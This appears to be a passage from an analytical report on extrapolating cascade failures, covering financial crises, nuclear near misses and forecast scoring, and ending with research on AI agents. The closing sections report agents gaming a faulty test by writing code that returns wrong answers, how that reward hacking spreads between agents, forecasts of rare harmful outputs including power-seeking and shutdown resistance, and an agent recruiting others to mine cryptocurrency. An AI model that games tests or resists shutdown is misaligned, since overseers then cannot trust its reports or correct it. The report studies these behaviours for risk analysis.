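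The argument shows that an estimate of λ from ordinary days can be badly wrong for crisis days. It does not establish the size of the error, because Danielsson does not measure how much λ differs between the two kinds of day, and it does not rule out other evidence about crisis behaviour.

### Each crisis changes the system

People also change a system after it fails. Danielsson points out that once a risk has caused a crisis, banks no longer overlook it, and their precautions change how prices move. The system is therefore different after a crisis, even on ordinary days. A VoxEU column on model risk warns against the common practice of calibrating on the 2008 crisis, because a single crisis is unlikely to predict the next one well.

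The resulting error can be in either direction. In *Perceived and actual risk*, Danielsson argues that risk models underestimate risk before a crisis and overestimate it afterwards. Before the crisis, the data come from a calm period in which risks are building up. Afterwards, the data include risks that people have since reduced, as with operational losses at banks.

Small failures also lead to repairs, so the record of past failures can be a poor guide to the remaining risk. Suppose a system has 100 common flaws, each of which causes a failure once a year on average, and 100 rare flaws, each of which does so once a century. Engineers fix every flaw the first time it causes a failure. After five years, they will have recorded and fixed about 99 common flaws and five rare ones, leaving about one common flaw and 95 rare ones. These repairs make the system safer, but if the rare flaws cause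 larger cascades, extrapolating from the recorded failures would not show how much risk remains.

### Earthquakes and sparse networks

In some systems, the same process produces events of very different sizes. An earthquake one magnitude higher releases about 32 times as much energy, and earthquakes of that size are about ten times rarer. This gives a tail index of about two thirds for energy, and the pattern holds over a wide range of magnitudes. Small and large earthquakes both begin with a rupture that spreads along a fault, and rock, unlike people, does not take protective action. Seismologists can therefore use small earthquakes, which are common, to estimate how often larger ones occur, up to the largest size that a region's faults can produce.

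Watts's model also has a range of conditions in which extrapolation works. When units have an average of 1.05 links, most will fail if a single neighbour fails, and cascades stop because they run out of links. Cascade sizes follow a power law with a tail index of 0.5, as in a branching process at λ = 1, so an analyst could estimate the frequency of larger cascades from that of smaller ones, up to the limit set by the network's size.

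Adding links to the same model without changing the rule produces the two peaks described above. An analyst therefore needs to know the network's structure as well as its cascade sizes. Watts wrote in 2002 that there was too little data on cascade sizes to tell which real systems have power laws and which have two peaks.

### Near misses at nuclear plants

A near miss can be informative about a large accident without being a smaller version of it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses near misses in this way to assess the risk of core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats. Plants have several barriers against this, such as backup generators and emergency cooling. When some of them fail, the NRC's analysts estimate the probability that the others would have failed as well:

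chance of an accident = chance of the near miss × chance that the remaining barriers fail, given the near miss.

Experience provides evidence for the first factor, and a model of the plant provides the second. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes the steps. Staff first screen the event reports that plants must submit. For a fault such as a broken pump, they calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. For an event such as a loss of power, they calculate the probability of core damage given everything that went wrong. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, although some plants have a higher threshold for events that shut down the reactor. A precursor is "important" if the result is at least one in 10,000 and "significant" if it is at least one in 1,000.

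On 10 August 2020, a storm with winds of up to about 130 miles per hour damaged all six external power connections at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The plant's two emergency diesel generators started and supplied its safety systems. Debris clogged a strainer in the water supply that cooled one of the generators, but operators bypassed the strainer. External power returned to the safety systems after about 25 hours. NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) puts the probability of core damage, given these events, at 8 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 1,250.

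The most likely route to core damage had a probability of roughly one in 3,600, about 35 percent of the overall probability. It required both generators and two separate cooling systems to fail, and operators to fail to restore power within 30 minutes. Without portable backup equipment, the overall probability would have been about ten times higher. The NRC rated the risk comparatively high even though the emergency systems kept working and inspectors found no violations.

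The calculation requires good estimates for barriers that did not fail, though it does not assume that core damage resembles an ordinary power cut. Some of these estimates were rough. Early data suggested that portable generators were three to ten times as likely as permanent ones to fail to start. The analysts multiplied the failure rates of portable equipment by three and listed this choice among the main uncertainties.

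They also had to allow for shared causes. Because the storm had filled the water with debris, they assumed that about one clogging event in eight would affect both generators' strainers. If each strainer had a 1 percent chance of clogging and the two clogged independently, the chance of both clogging would be one in 10,000. With the shared cause, that chance is more than ten times as high.

Even with near misses, a few events can dominate the total. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) says that staff selected 24 of the 165 event reports from 2024 for analysis and found nine precursors, plus a tenth that had no event report. They identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. One more storm like the one in Iowa, or one fewer, would have changed the ten-year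 total considerably.

Near misses also lead to changes, so the objection about learning still applies. After the Iowa storm, the NRC presented its findings to the industry and issued a notice about them. But when a plant adds a generator, analysts can update a model of barriers to include it, which they can't do with a curve fitted to past accidents.

### Crisis behaviour without a full crisis

A partial crisis can show how people behave when they are trying to survive. When the investment firm Archegos could not meet demands for more collateral, four banks that had financed its trades had to decide whether to sell at once. According to Danielsson, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs acted almost immediately and mostly avoided losses, while Nomura and Credit Suisse hesitated and lost about $2 billion and $5.5 billion, respectively. The financial system was not in crisis, but the episode is evidence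 of how quickly banks sell when their own money is at risk.

The evidence comes from only four banks, and they did not all respond alike. Partial crises may also be a biased sample. Some stay partial because enough banks keep lending, so a modeller who relies on them could underestimate how many banks would stop lending in a full crisis.

In markets with strict rules, a modeller can calculate some crisis behaviour without having observed a crisis. Suppose a fund holds assets of 100, has borrowed 80, and has agreed never to hold assets worth more than five times its own capital. If prices fall by 5 percent, its capital drops from 20 to 15 and it must sell assets worth 20. If they fall by 10 percent, its capital drops to 10 and it must sell 40. This calculation doesn't show how far the sales would push prices down, and lenders or regulators may relax the limit when many funds reach it at once.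 Danielsson's argument still applies to any decision that the rules leave open.

### Two systems with the same record

Two hypothetical systems, A and B, each have 10,000 units. In both, each failure causes an average of 0.5 others, with the Poisson distribution used earlier. The only difference is that all units in system B depend on a shared controller that can handle up to 19 failures at a time. The twentieth overloads it, and every unit stops.

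Cascades of fewer than 20 failures are equally common in both systems. About one cascade in 1,200 reaches 20 failures, so after 1,000 cascades there is a 44 percent chance that neither the controller nor any unit in B has been exposed to that many. Suppose this is the case and A has, by chance, produced exactly the same cascades. An analyst with both records would estimate the same λ for each system, with a standard error of only about 0.016.

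The analyst would then calculate that a cascade of 1,000 failures or more has a probability of less than 10⁻⁸⁰ in either system. This is correct for A, but in B the probability is about 8 × 10⁻⁴ per cascade. No statistical method could distinguish the systems by the sizes of these cascades, because they are identical.

Other evidence could easily distinguish A from B. An engineer with a diagram of B would see the shared controller, and a record of its load would show that it was close to its limit during a cascade of 18 failures. In a precursor analysis, that cascade would count as a near miss in B but not in A. The engineer could also disable 20 units in a test copy of each system and compare the results, provided the copy of B included the controller.

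### When extrapolation is defensible

The case for extrapolating from small cascades to large ones depends mostly on this kind of evidence about how the system works. A modeller can start by estimating λ separately for early and late stages of cascades, and for light and heavy loads. If λ stays the same, a single mechanism is more plausible, at least up to the size of the largest cascade on record. At the North American utility, λ rose as cascades progressed.

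System B shows that the absence of a rise in λ is not enough to justify extrapolation. The modeller also needs a map of hubs and shared components, with the load at which each would fail, and a reason to expect the units to follow the same rule under stress. Physical laws provide such a reason for earthquakes, and contracts provide a weaker one for some financial markets. The system must also change slowly enough for the record to describe its present state. Where these conditions hold, it may be reasonable to extrapolate from cascades of 50 failures to cascades of 100, but extrapolating to 10,000 requires evidence that no new mechanism starts in between.

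Agent ecosystems currently meet few of these conditions. Many agents depend on the same few models, which act as hubs, and developers replace those models often. Agents might also follow a threshold rule, rejecting a false claim from one source but accepting it after several other agents have repeated it. A company could still reasonably extrapolate over a short range within its own agents, between model updates. For a failure across many companies, near misses are more promising evidence than cascade sizes, but analysts would need to know how often barriers such as human approval and spending limits fail, and how often they fail together.

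## Why tests on new data cannot settle the tail

A modeller might test a crisis model out of sample by calibrating it on the years up to 2000, forecasting each later year, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Economists often refit the model every year, so that each forecast uses only earlier data. These tests are good for exposing models that match the past only because they have many adjustable parameters. But most records contain too few systemic crises to test forecasts of them this way.

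### Scoring a probability forecast

If a model gives a 2 percent chance of a crisis and no crisis comes, the model may still have been wrong. Analysts therefore give each forecast a penalty, called a score, and average the scores over many forecasts. For events that either happen or don't, the most common choice is the Brier score:

score = (forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

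Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) stress in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that a scoring rule must be proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, is proper. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals p. A rule that used the absolute difference instead would not be proper, because a forecaster who believed that the chance of a crisis was 2 percent would get the best expected score by always forecasting zero.

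A forecast of size is a whole probability distribution. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the observed size. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies the Brier score at every possible threshold x and adds up the results:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx.

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the size is at most x, y is the observed size, and 1[y ≤ x] equals 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise.

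### How many years a test needs

Suppose a model puts the chance of a crisis at 1 percent a year, and the true chance is 2 percent. An analyst wants a test that rejects a correct forecast at most 5 percent of the time (5 percent significance) and rejects this wrong one 80 percent of the time (80 percent power).

Over n independent years, the forecast implies 0.01n crises on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0995√n. The truth implies 0.02n, with a standard deviation of 0.14√n. If the counts roughly follow a bell curve, the cut-off for rejection must be 1.645 standard deviations above the first average and 0.842 below the second:

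0.01n + 1.645 × 0.0995√n = 0.02n − 0.842 × 0.14√n.

This gives √n ≈ 28.2 and n ≈ 793, or about 800 years. The analyst would expect eight crises if the forecast were right and 16 if the truth were 2 percent, and would reject the forecast after 13 or more. (Without the bell-curve approximation, the answer is closer to 900.)

| Forecast | True chance per year | Independent years needed |
|---|---|---|
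| 10% | 20% | 70 |
| 1% | 2% | 800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 8,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 300 |

A forecast that is too low by a factor of ten can take centuries to reject. Smaller errors are harder to detect. If a model forecasts an annual crisis probability of 1 percent and the true probability is 2 percent, the test has only a 10 percent chance of detecting the error with 56 years of data, the length of the record that Laeven and Valencia compiled. There is also a 32 percent chance that those years contain no crisis, and the 1 percent forecast would then get a better Brier score than the correct forecast of 2 percent.

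Splitting the years into weeks would not help, because the number of crises would stay the same. A better scoring rule would not help either. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Lerch and colleagues apply to forecast comparisons, the most powerful test between two given forecasts uses the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the data. In this example, that ratio depends only on the number of crises.

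Pooling countries provides less independent data than it seems to. The 38 OECD members provide 2,128 country-years since 1970, well over 800, but their 46 crises contain about as much information as five independent ones because so many began in 2007 or 2008. By the same measure, the 2,128 country-years are worth about 230 independent years.

### A wrong tail with a nearly perfect score

An analyst with unlimited time could distinguish 1 percent from 2 percent. The tail index α is harder to test because, as Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, no scoring rule for reported values of α always gives the true value the best expected score.

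Suppose, for contradiction, that such a rule exists. Take two sources of cascades, one with α = 1 and one with α = 2, and let each cascade come from the first source with probability w. Because the heavier tail dominates at large sizes, the mixture has α = 1 whenever w is above zero. Compare one forecaster who always reports 1 with another who always reports 2. The second must have the better expected score at w = 0, and the first must have it at w = 1. The difference between their expected scores is linear in w, so they tie at some w between 0 and 1. But α is 1 at that point, so the first forecaster should score strictly better.

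Asking for the whole distribution does not solve the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb also prove that, under any proper scoring rule, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score as close as one likes to that of the true distribution. They construct such a forecast by mixing the true distribution with a heavier-tailed one, which gets a tiny weight ε.

For example, suppose cascade sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 failures, so a cascade of more than 1,000 failures is practically impossible. A forecaster moves one millionth of the probability to a power law with α = 1.5 that starts at 1,000. The expected CRPS is 5 for the true distribution and about 1.5 billionths higher for the altered one. Yet in a system with 1,000 cascades a day, the altered forecast implies a cascade that large about every three years.

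With any proper rule, the difference in expected score is at most

ε/(1 − ε) × K,

where K depends on the two original distributions but not on ε. The forecaster can make this as small as they like by reducing ε, and the tail index will still be 1.5. A strictly proper rule, under which only the true distribution gets the best expected score, would eventually expose any particular wrong forecast. But no fixed number of observations is enough to expose all of them.

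Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) show in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using many scoring rules at once also fails to catch a wrong tail, even though a forecast that nearly ties with the true distribution under one rule may do badly under another. If a collection of rules always kept a minimum distance between the true distribution and every forecast with a heavier tail, it would also have to give unlimited penalties to some forecasts whose tails are too light. It then could not rank two imperfect forecasts by how wrong their tails are, although ranking imperfect forecasts is the main use of scores.

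Forecasts can score almost the same even when they differ a lot. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, derive the expected CRPS when both the truth and the forecast are generalized Pareto distributions. If the true distribution has scale 1 and shape 0.1, then by their formula a forecaster who halves both parameters gets an expected score of 0.68, and so does one who multiplies both by 1.63. A perfect forecast would get 0.58.

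| Forecast | Expected CRPS | Chance of a size above 20 |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.58 | 1 in 59,000 |
| Both parameters halved | 0.68 | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| Both multiplied by 1.63 | 0.68 | 1 in 850 |

The two wrong forecasts have the same CRPS, although one puts the chance of a size above 20 about four million times higher than the other. The CRPS depends mostly on ordinary sizes, where one forecast is too low by about as much as the other is too high.

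### The same objection applies to the variance

In *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023) think that critics have drawn too strong a conclusion from these proofs. They note that the same construction works for the variance, which few would call an exotic property of the tail. In the exponential example, the variance is 100. Moving one millionth of the probability to a size of 1 million raises the variance to about 1 million, again with almost no effect on the expected score.

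In their view, a scoring rule can test a model only over the range of values in the data. If the true distribution is altered by adding a tail with probability ε, and nε is small, no method can distinguish the altered distribution from the true one using n observations. With 10,000 cascades and ε equal to one millionth, nε is 0.01, and there is a 99 percent chance that none of the cascades comes from the added tail. Telling the two distributions apart requires an assumption about how the tail relates to the observed sizes, and extreme-value theory supplies one.

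Ólafsdóttir and colleagues therefore still recommend scores for practical work on extremes. A hydrologist with a long record of yearly rainfall maxima can fit a distribution to them and score its forecasts of future maxima like any other forecast. Brehmer and Strokorb also concede that users often care less about the tail index than about a high quantile, such as the loss that a bank exceeds on one day in 100, or about the average loss beyond it. Scoring rules exist for the quantile alone and for the quantile and the average together.

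The reply is convincing for rainfall, where many stations record a new maximum each year. It is weak for systemic crises, because the sizes that matter are mostly larger than any in the data.

### What forecast calibration can test in the tail

An analyst can check whether forecasts are calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match later frequencies, instead of ranking them by score. Allen and colleagues show that a forecast can pass the standard calibration check over its whole range and still be wrong in the tail. They propose checking separately how often outcomes exceed a high threshold t and by how much.

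For the first check, the analyst divides the number of exceedances by the number that the forecasts implied:

occurrence ratio = observed exceedances / sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t.

A ratio of 2 means that exceedances were twice as common as forecast. For the second, the analyst calculates for every exceedance y

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

Here z is the forecast probability that an exceedance is no larger than y. If the forecast sizes are right, the values of z are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the forecast tail is too light, too many values lie near 1. Both checks are necessary because a forecast can describe the sizes of exceedances perfectly and still put their frequency at a tenth of its true value.

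Allen and colleagues applied the checks to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. They compared two ways of correcting a weather model's output, one based on a logistic distribution and one on a generalised extreme value distribution, which allows a heavier tail. The logistic version's average CRPS was about 1 percent better, but it failed both checks decisively at thresholds of 10 and 15 millimetres a day because its tail was too light. The generalised extreme value version did much better, but it narrowly failed a test of the occurrence ratio at 15 millimetres, at the 5 percent level.

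This is the kind of error an analyst would most like to catch in a cascade model, and the average score did not show it. But rain exceeds 15 millimetres on about one day in 200, so the data contained roughly 400 exceedances. If exceedances were independent, the standard error of the occurrence ratio would be about 5 percent with 400 of them and about 45 percent with five. For the second check, Allen and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and expected distributions of z. With 400 exceedances, a gap of 0.07 is enough to reject a forecast at the 5 percent level, but with five the gap has to exceed 0.56.

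A forecast can also pass both checks yet be of little use. A model that issued the correct long-run distribution every year would be well calibrated in the tail but would not distinguish a dangerous year from a safe one.

### Judging forecasters only by disasters

Even though crises are rare, models have to be tested on the quiet years too. If only the disasters counted, always predicting disaster would be a good strategy, and skilful forecasters would look incompetent. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma.

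They demonstrate this with a simulation of 10,000 cases. The outcome has an overall standard deviation of 1 and varies around an average that changes from case to case. The best forecaster knows the average in each case. A second forecaster always gives the long-run average, and an "extremist" knows the average in each case but adds 2.5 to it.

| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
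|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but wins when the comparison includes only the highest outcomes. The best forecaster does badly on those because many of them were largely due to bad luck, which nobody could have predicted.

After the 2008 crisis, the press celebrated economists who had predicted it, and few commentators checked how often those economists had predicted crises that never came. Scientists faced more serious consequences in Italy after an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009. In 2012, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld the official's conviction, with a shorter sentence.

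Analysts can avoid the dilemma by grouping cases by forecast rather than by outcome. For example, they might take all the years with a forecast crisis probability above 10 percent and count how many had a crisis. For forecasts of size, they can use a version of the CRPS that counts only thresholds above a chosen level. This version is proper, but giving more weight to the scores of cases with large outcomes would make the CRPS improper.

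The choice of level still matters. In simulations by Taillardat and colleagues, the ranking of imperfect forecasters changed as the level rose, so a forecaster could choose a level that made their own forecasts look better. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues think the people who use the forecasts should ideally choose the level.

### Early-warning models

Economists have tested crisis forecasts on withheld data for years. The tests work well for individual banks, which fail much more often than whole banking systems. *Failing Banks* (2025) measures accuracy by the AUC, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a bank that fails than to one that survives. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For forecasts one year ahead, it reports AUCs on withheld data of up to 0.85 for US banks between 1863 and 1934 and up to 0.95 between 1959 and 2024. Both are almost as high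 as on the data used for fitting. For crises of whole financial systems, it cites typical AUCs of 0.65 to 0.75, even on the data used for fitting.

The AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases. Dividing every forecast probability by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, so a high AUC is no evidence that the probabilities are right.

*Do International Reserve Holdings Still Predict Economic Crises?* (Giannakis, Gogas and colleagues, 2025) has one of the larger samples among recent studies of national crises. It covers 79 countries from 1970 to 2017, with 184 currency, banking and debt crises and 2,896 quiet cases. The best of the eight machine-learning methods compared, which combines many decision trees, identified 149 of the 184 crises, or 81 percent. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on crises and on quiet cases, was 72.9 percent. This implies that it classified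 about 65 percent of the quiet cases correctly and raised roughly 1,000 false alarms.

A crisis therefore followed about 13 percent of alarms. The alarms were still useful, because the risk without one was about 2 percent. But these figures measure only whether a crisis occurs, so they would not test a forecast of its size even if none of the 184 crises had helped to fit the model.

Withheld data become a weaker test each time researchers reuse them, and new algorithms appear much faster than new crises. *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction* (Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues, 2021) used data from 17 countries between 1870 and 2016, and found that most of the more flexible machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a standard statistical method, out of sample. Logistic regression has done better on other data. *New forecasting methods for an old problem*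 (du Plessis and Fritsche, 2025) then tested 13 algorithms on 147 years of crises in 17 countries, the same number of countries and length of record as the 2021 study.

Suppose 20 models each raise an alarm at random half the time, and the withheld data contain five crises. Each model has a 1 in 32 chance of catching all five, and there is a 47 percent chance that at least one of the 20 does. If one does, a researcher who published only that model would appear to have predicted every crisis.

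Some tests include even fewer crises. *Answering the Queen*, by Fouliard, Howell and Rey, combines 26 models for France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, and reports that the combination can predict a systemic crisis three years ahead out of sample. *Machine Learning and Financial Crises* (Diebold, 2019) discusses that work favourably and reproduces the results for France. The test covers 25 quarters, from the third quarter of 2003 to the third quarter of 2009. One way of combining the models had a typical error of 0.233, compared with 0.351 for a simple average of them. The improvement is large, but those quarters include only one crisis, that of 2008.

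### When a crisis starts and how large it becomes

Early-warning models mostly predict whether a crisis will start. The chance of a very large one has two factors:

chance of a very large crisis = chance that a crisis starts × chance that it becomes very large, once started.

Quiet years provide evidence about how often crises start, but none about how often a crisis becomes very large. Even if a model predicted every start perfectly, an analyst would need about 150 independent crises to tell whether one in 10 became very large or only one in 20, with the same significance and power as before. Laeven and Valencia list 164 crises worldwide since 1970, but many are closely connected.

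Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, tested whether economists could explain how severe the crisis was in each country, leaving aside its timing. For 107 countries, they combined changes in output, share prices, the exchange rate and the country's credit rating into one measure of severity. They then tried to explain it with more than 60 indicators from 2006 or earlier, including credit growth, house prices, bank regulation and foreign debt. Only the rise in share prices before the crisis robustly predicted severity.

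This should have been easier than real forecasting, because Rose and Spiegel already knew that a crisis had happened and which countries it had hit. They suggest several possible explanations, including causes that differed between countries, a global shock whose effects were unrelated to the indicators, and contagion, which their model leaves out. In an update, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis* (2011), they again found few reliable indicators, although countries with current-account surpluses seemed better protected from slowdowns.

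Their negative result concerns differences between countries within one global crisis. It does not rule out forecasting how severe the next crisis will be for the world as a whole, though 2008 provides only one observation for that purpose.

Newer methods forecast sizes directly. An article from the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) describes one that uses decision trees to forecast the full distribution of future conditions in key US markets. Analysts can check such forecasts at common levels of stress, but the article still calls market stress difficult to predict.

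Operators of AI agents could run the same checks on routine failures, using thresholds that their agents cross hundreds of times between model updates. If a forecast passed, analysts could place some trust in it for failures up to about the size of the largest one in the test. Agent ecosystems have no past crises to hold out as test data, so analysts would have to justify forecasts of larger failures with evidence about how agents influence one another.

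## What has been measured in populations of AI agents

Evidence about how AI agents influence one another comes mostly from experiments, with some data from a social network whose users are agents. None of it includes a systemic crisis. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues knew of no catastrophic losses from interacting agents, but there have been enough incidents since then that this needs to be checked again.

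### Has there been an agent crisis?

In November 2026, a run of technology failures led to widespread speculation about AI. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, describe the main ones. On 11 November, Microsoft's email and other workplace services failed around the world. Two days later, a network malfunction at the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on 16 November, and the next day Apple, the hotel group Marriott and the National Security Agency had outages.

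The grounding of flights could count as a systemic crisis in air travel, because it stopped a whole system from working. But there is no evidence that AI agents caused it, or that the outages were linked. Microsoft blamed a defect in a network fix and said AI and agents did not cause its outage. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. According to *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), the aviation authority blamed a flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment. Microsoft's outage was a cascade, but only within one company. The defect coincided with heavy traffic and reduced capacity, and servers became overloaded during attempts to recover.

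Several outages can occur in one week without a common cause. Walker reports that five major outages in 30 days is typical. If they occur independently at that rate, about one week in nine will have three or more. The 30 days before Walker's article had only three major outages, although users reported more problems in the final week than in any other week of the past year.

AI is indirectly connected to the outages. AI tools have found many security flaws, and organisations are hurrying to install patches, which can themselves cause failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. If hurried patches had disabled thousands of organisations at once, that would have been a common shock, but it would have hit ordinary computers rather than AI agents.

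Smaller incidents that do involve agents are common. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm, although Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, asks about the others. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that looked for exposed AI models and recruited other agents to mine cryptocurrency. This may be contagion between agents outside the laboratory, but stealing computing power is much less severe than stopping a whole ecosystem.

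As of early December 2026, there is still no crisis among AI agents that analysts can use to calibrate their models. The small incidents could help them estimate how often cascades start, but to estimate how far cascades spread, they would also need to know which incidents caused others.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in one model

The first failure in a cascade is easier to study than what follows, because a developer can test a single model many thousands of times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used extreme-value theory to forecast behaviour too rare to appear in such tests. A typical test has hundreds or thousands of queries, but users send billions a day.

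Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can lead to a refusal 9,999 times and to dangerous instructions once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of the unwanted output the query's elicitation probability, p. A developer can measure it by sampling many answers to the same query, or calculate the chance of one specific answer directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Even a query that got a harmless answer can therefore help in estimating the risk of a harmful one, much as a near miss at a nuclear plant helps in estimating the risk of an accident.

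The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure p for every query in the test.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high: ln(share) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to the rarer queries that will turn up in use.

With a straight line, the logarithm of p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 10^(−2.7), or 0.2 percent, for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and 10^(−1.8), or 1.7 percent, for the most dangerous in 100,000.

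Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That rose to 86 percent when they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed badly. But the method underestimated the risk in only 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a lognormal model fitted to all the queries. It also worked for multiple-choice questions that tested whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off.

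The conditions for extrapolating are much better here than for operational losses at banks. The developer can add observations at will, the model stays the same, and the experiments extrapolate by a factor of 1,000 at most. But the method assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't. In an agent ecosystem, much of what an agent reads comes from other agents, so one agent's failure can change the queries that the next one receives.

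The method can forecast how often failures start, such as the chance that at least one of a million queries produces a harmful answer. It doesn't estimate how many other agents will fail as a result, which a cascade model also needs.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents can behave very differently once they see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. The agents ran on six commercial models. Vaid preregistered the design, sample size and main comparisons of each experiment.

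Each agent received a programming problem and tests to check its code. One test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. A forecast based on tests of single agents would have been far too low.

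Vaid could change one detail at a time and so separate contagion from shared causes, which is impossible from the timing of failures alone. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it. The first wave of cheating was therefore a common shock from a shared instruction, and contagion then added to it.

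Catching a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Each cheat stayed in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw one still cheated. In another experiment, adding a line that said an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 percent to 68 percent.

To study spread over longer distances, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with nothing marked as accepted. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted agent began cheating to 30 percent three rounds later. When the honest agents also posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached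 only 12 percent. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest.

That gap is strong evidence of contagion, but it probably overstates the effect of one agent on another. Only six agents in a network could see the planted cheater, about 3 percent of the 191 that Vaid had not planted. Even if all six copied it, at least 8 percent of the remaining agents must have cheated for other reasons in that first round. The overall figure of 2 percent must therefore include rounds or networks where such cheating was much rarer. A further experiment suggests that seeing honest teammates fail is one reason. After seeing six of them fail the faulty test, 14 percent of agents cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record. In later rounds, agents with cheating neighbours may also have differed from the rest in other ways, because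 Vaid did not assign those neighbours at random.

The results also depended heavily on the task and the model. On the other problem used in the networks, all 3,055 submissions were honest, despite the planted cheater. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

### From adoption rate to branching ratio

The 44 percent is an adoption rate, the share of exposed agents who cheat. Calculating λ, the number of failures that each failure causes, from this rate requires knowing how many agents each failure can reach, how often they are exposed and how long a failing agent goes on failing. Without that information, multiplying the 44 percent by six neighbours does not establish that λ is 2.6, a value high enough for a single cheat to take over most of a large network.

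A quarter of the agents in Vaid's networks were planted honest ones that could not start cheating. A cheater could therefore influence about 4.5 neighbours on average rather than six. Many of those neighbours would also have seen other cheaters, so one cheater cannot take full credit for each new one. Suppose that every cheating neighbour has the same, independent chance of persuading an agent, and ignore agents who would have cheated anyway. The same adoption rate of 44 percent then implies very different values of λ:

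| Cheating neighbours each exposed agent saw | Chance that one neighbour persuades it | λ with 4.5 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 18% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 13% | 0.6 |

In practice, exposures do not act independently. With another OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, 17 percent of agents cheated with no accepted cheat in view, 58 percent with one and 68 percent with three. If each exposure had acted independently, three would have raised the rate to 89 percent. The difference may be because some agents or problems are more resistant than others. If later exposures add little, the first one accounts for most of the adoption rate, and λ is closer to the top of the table.

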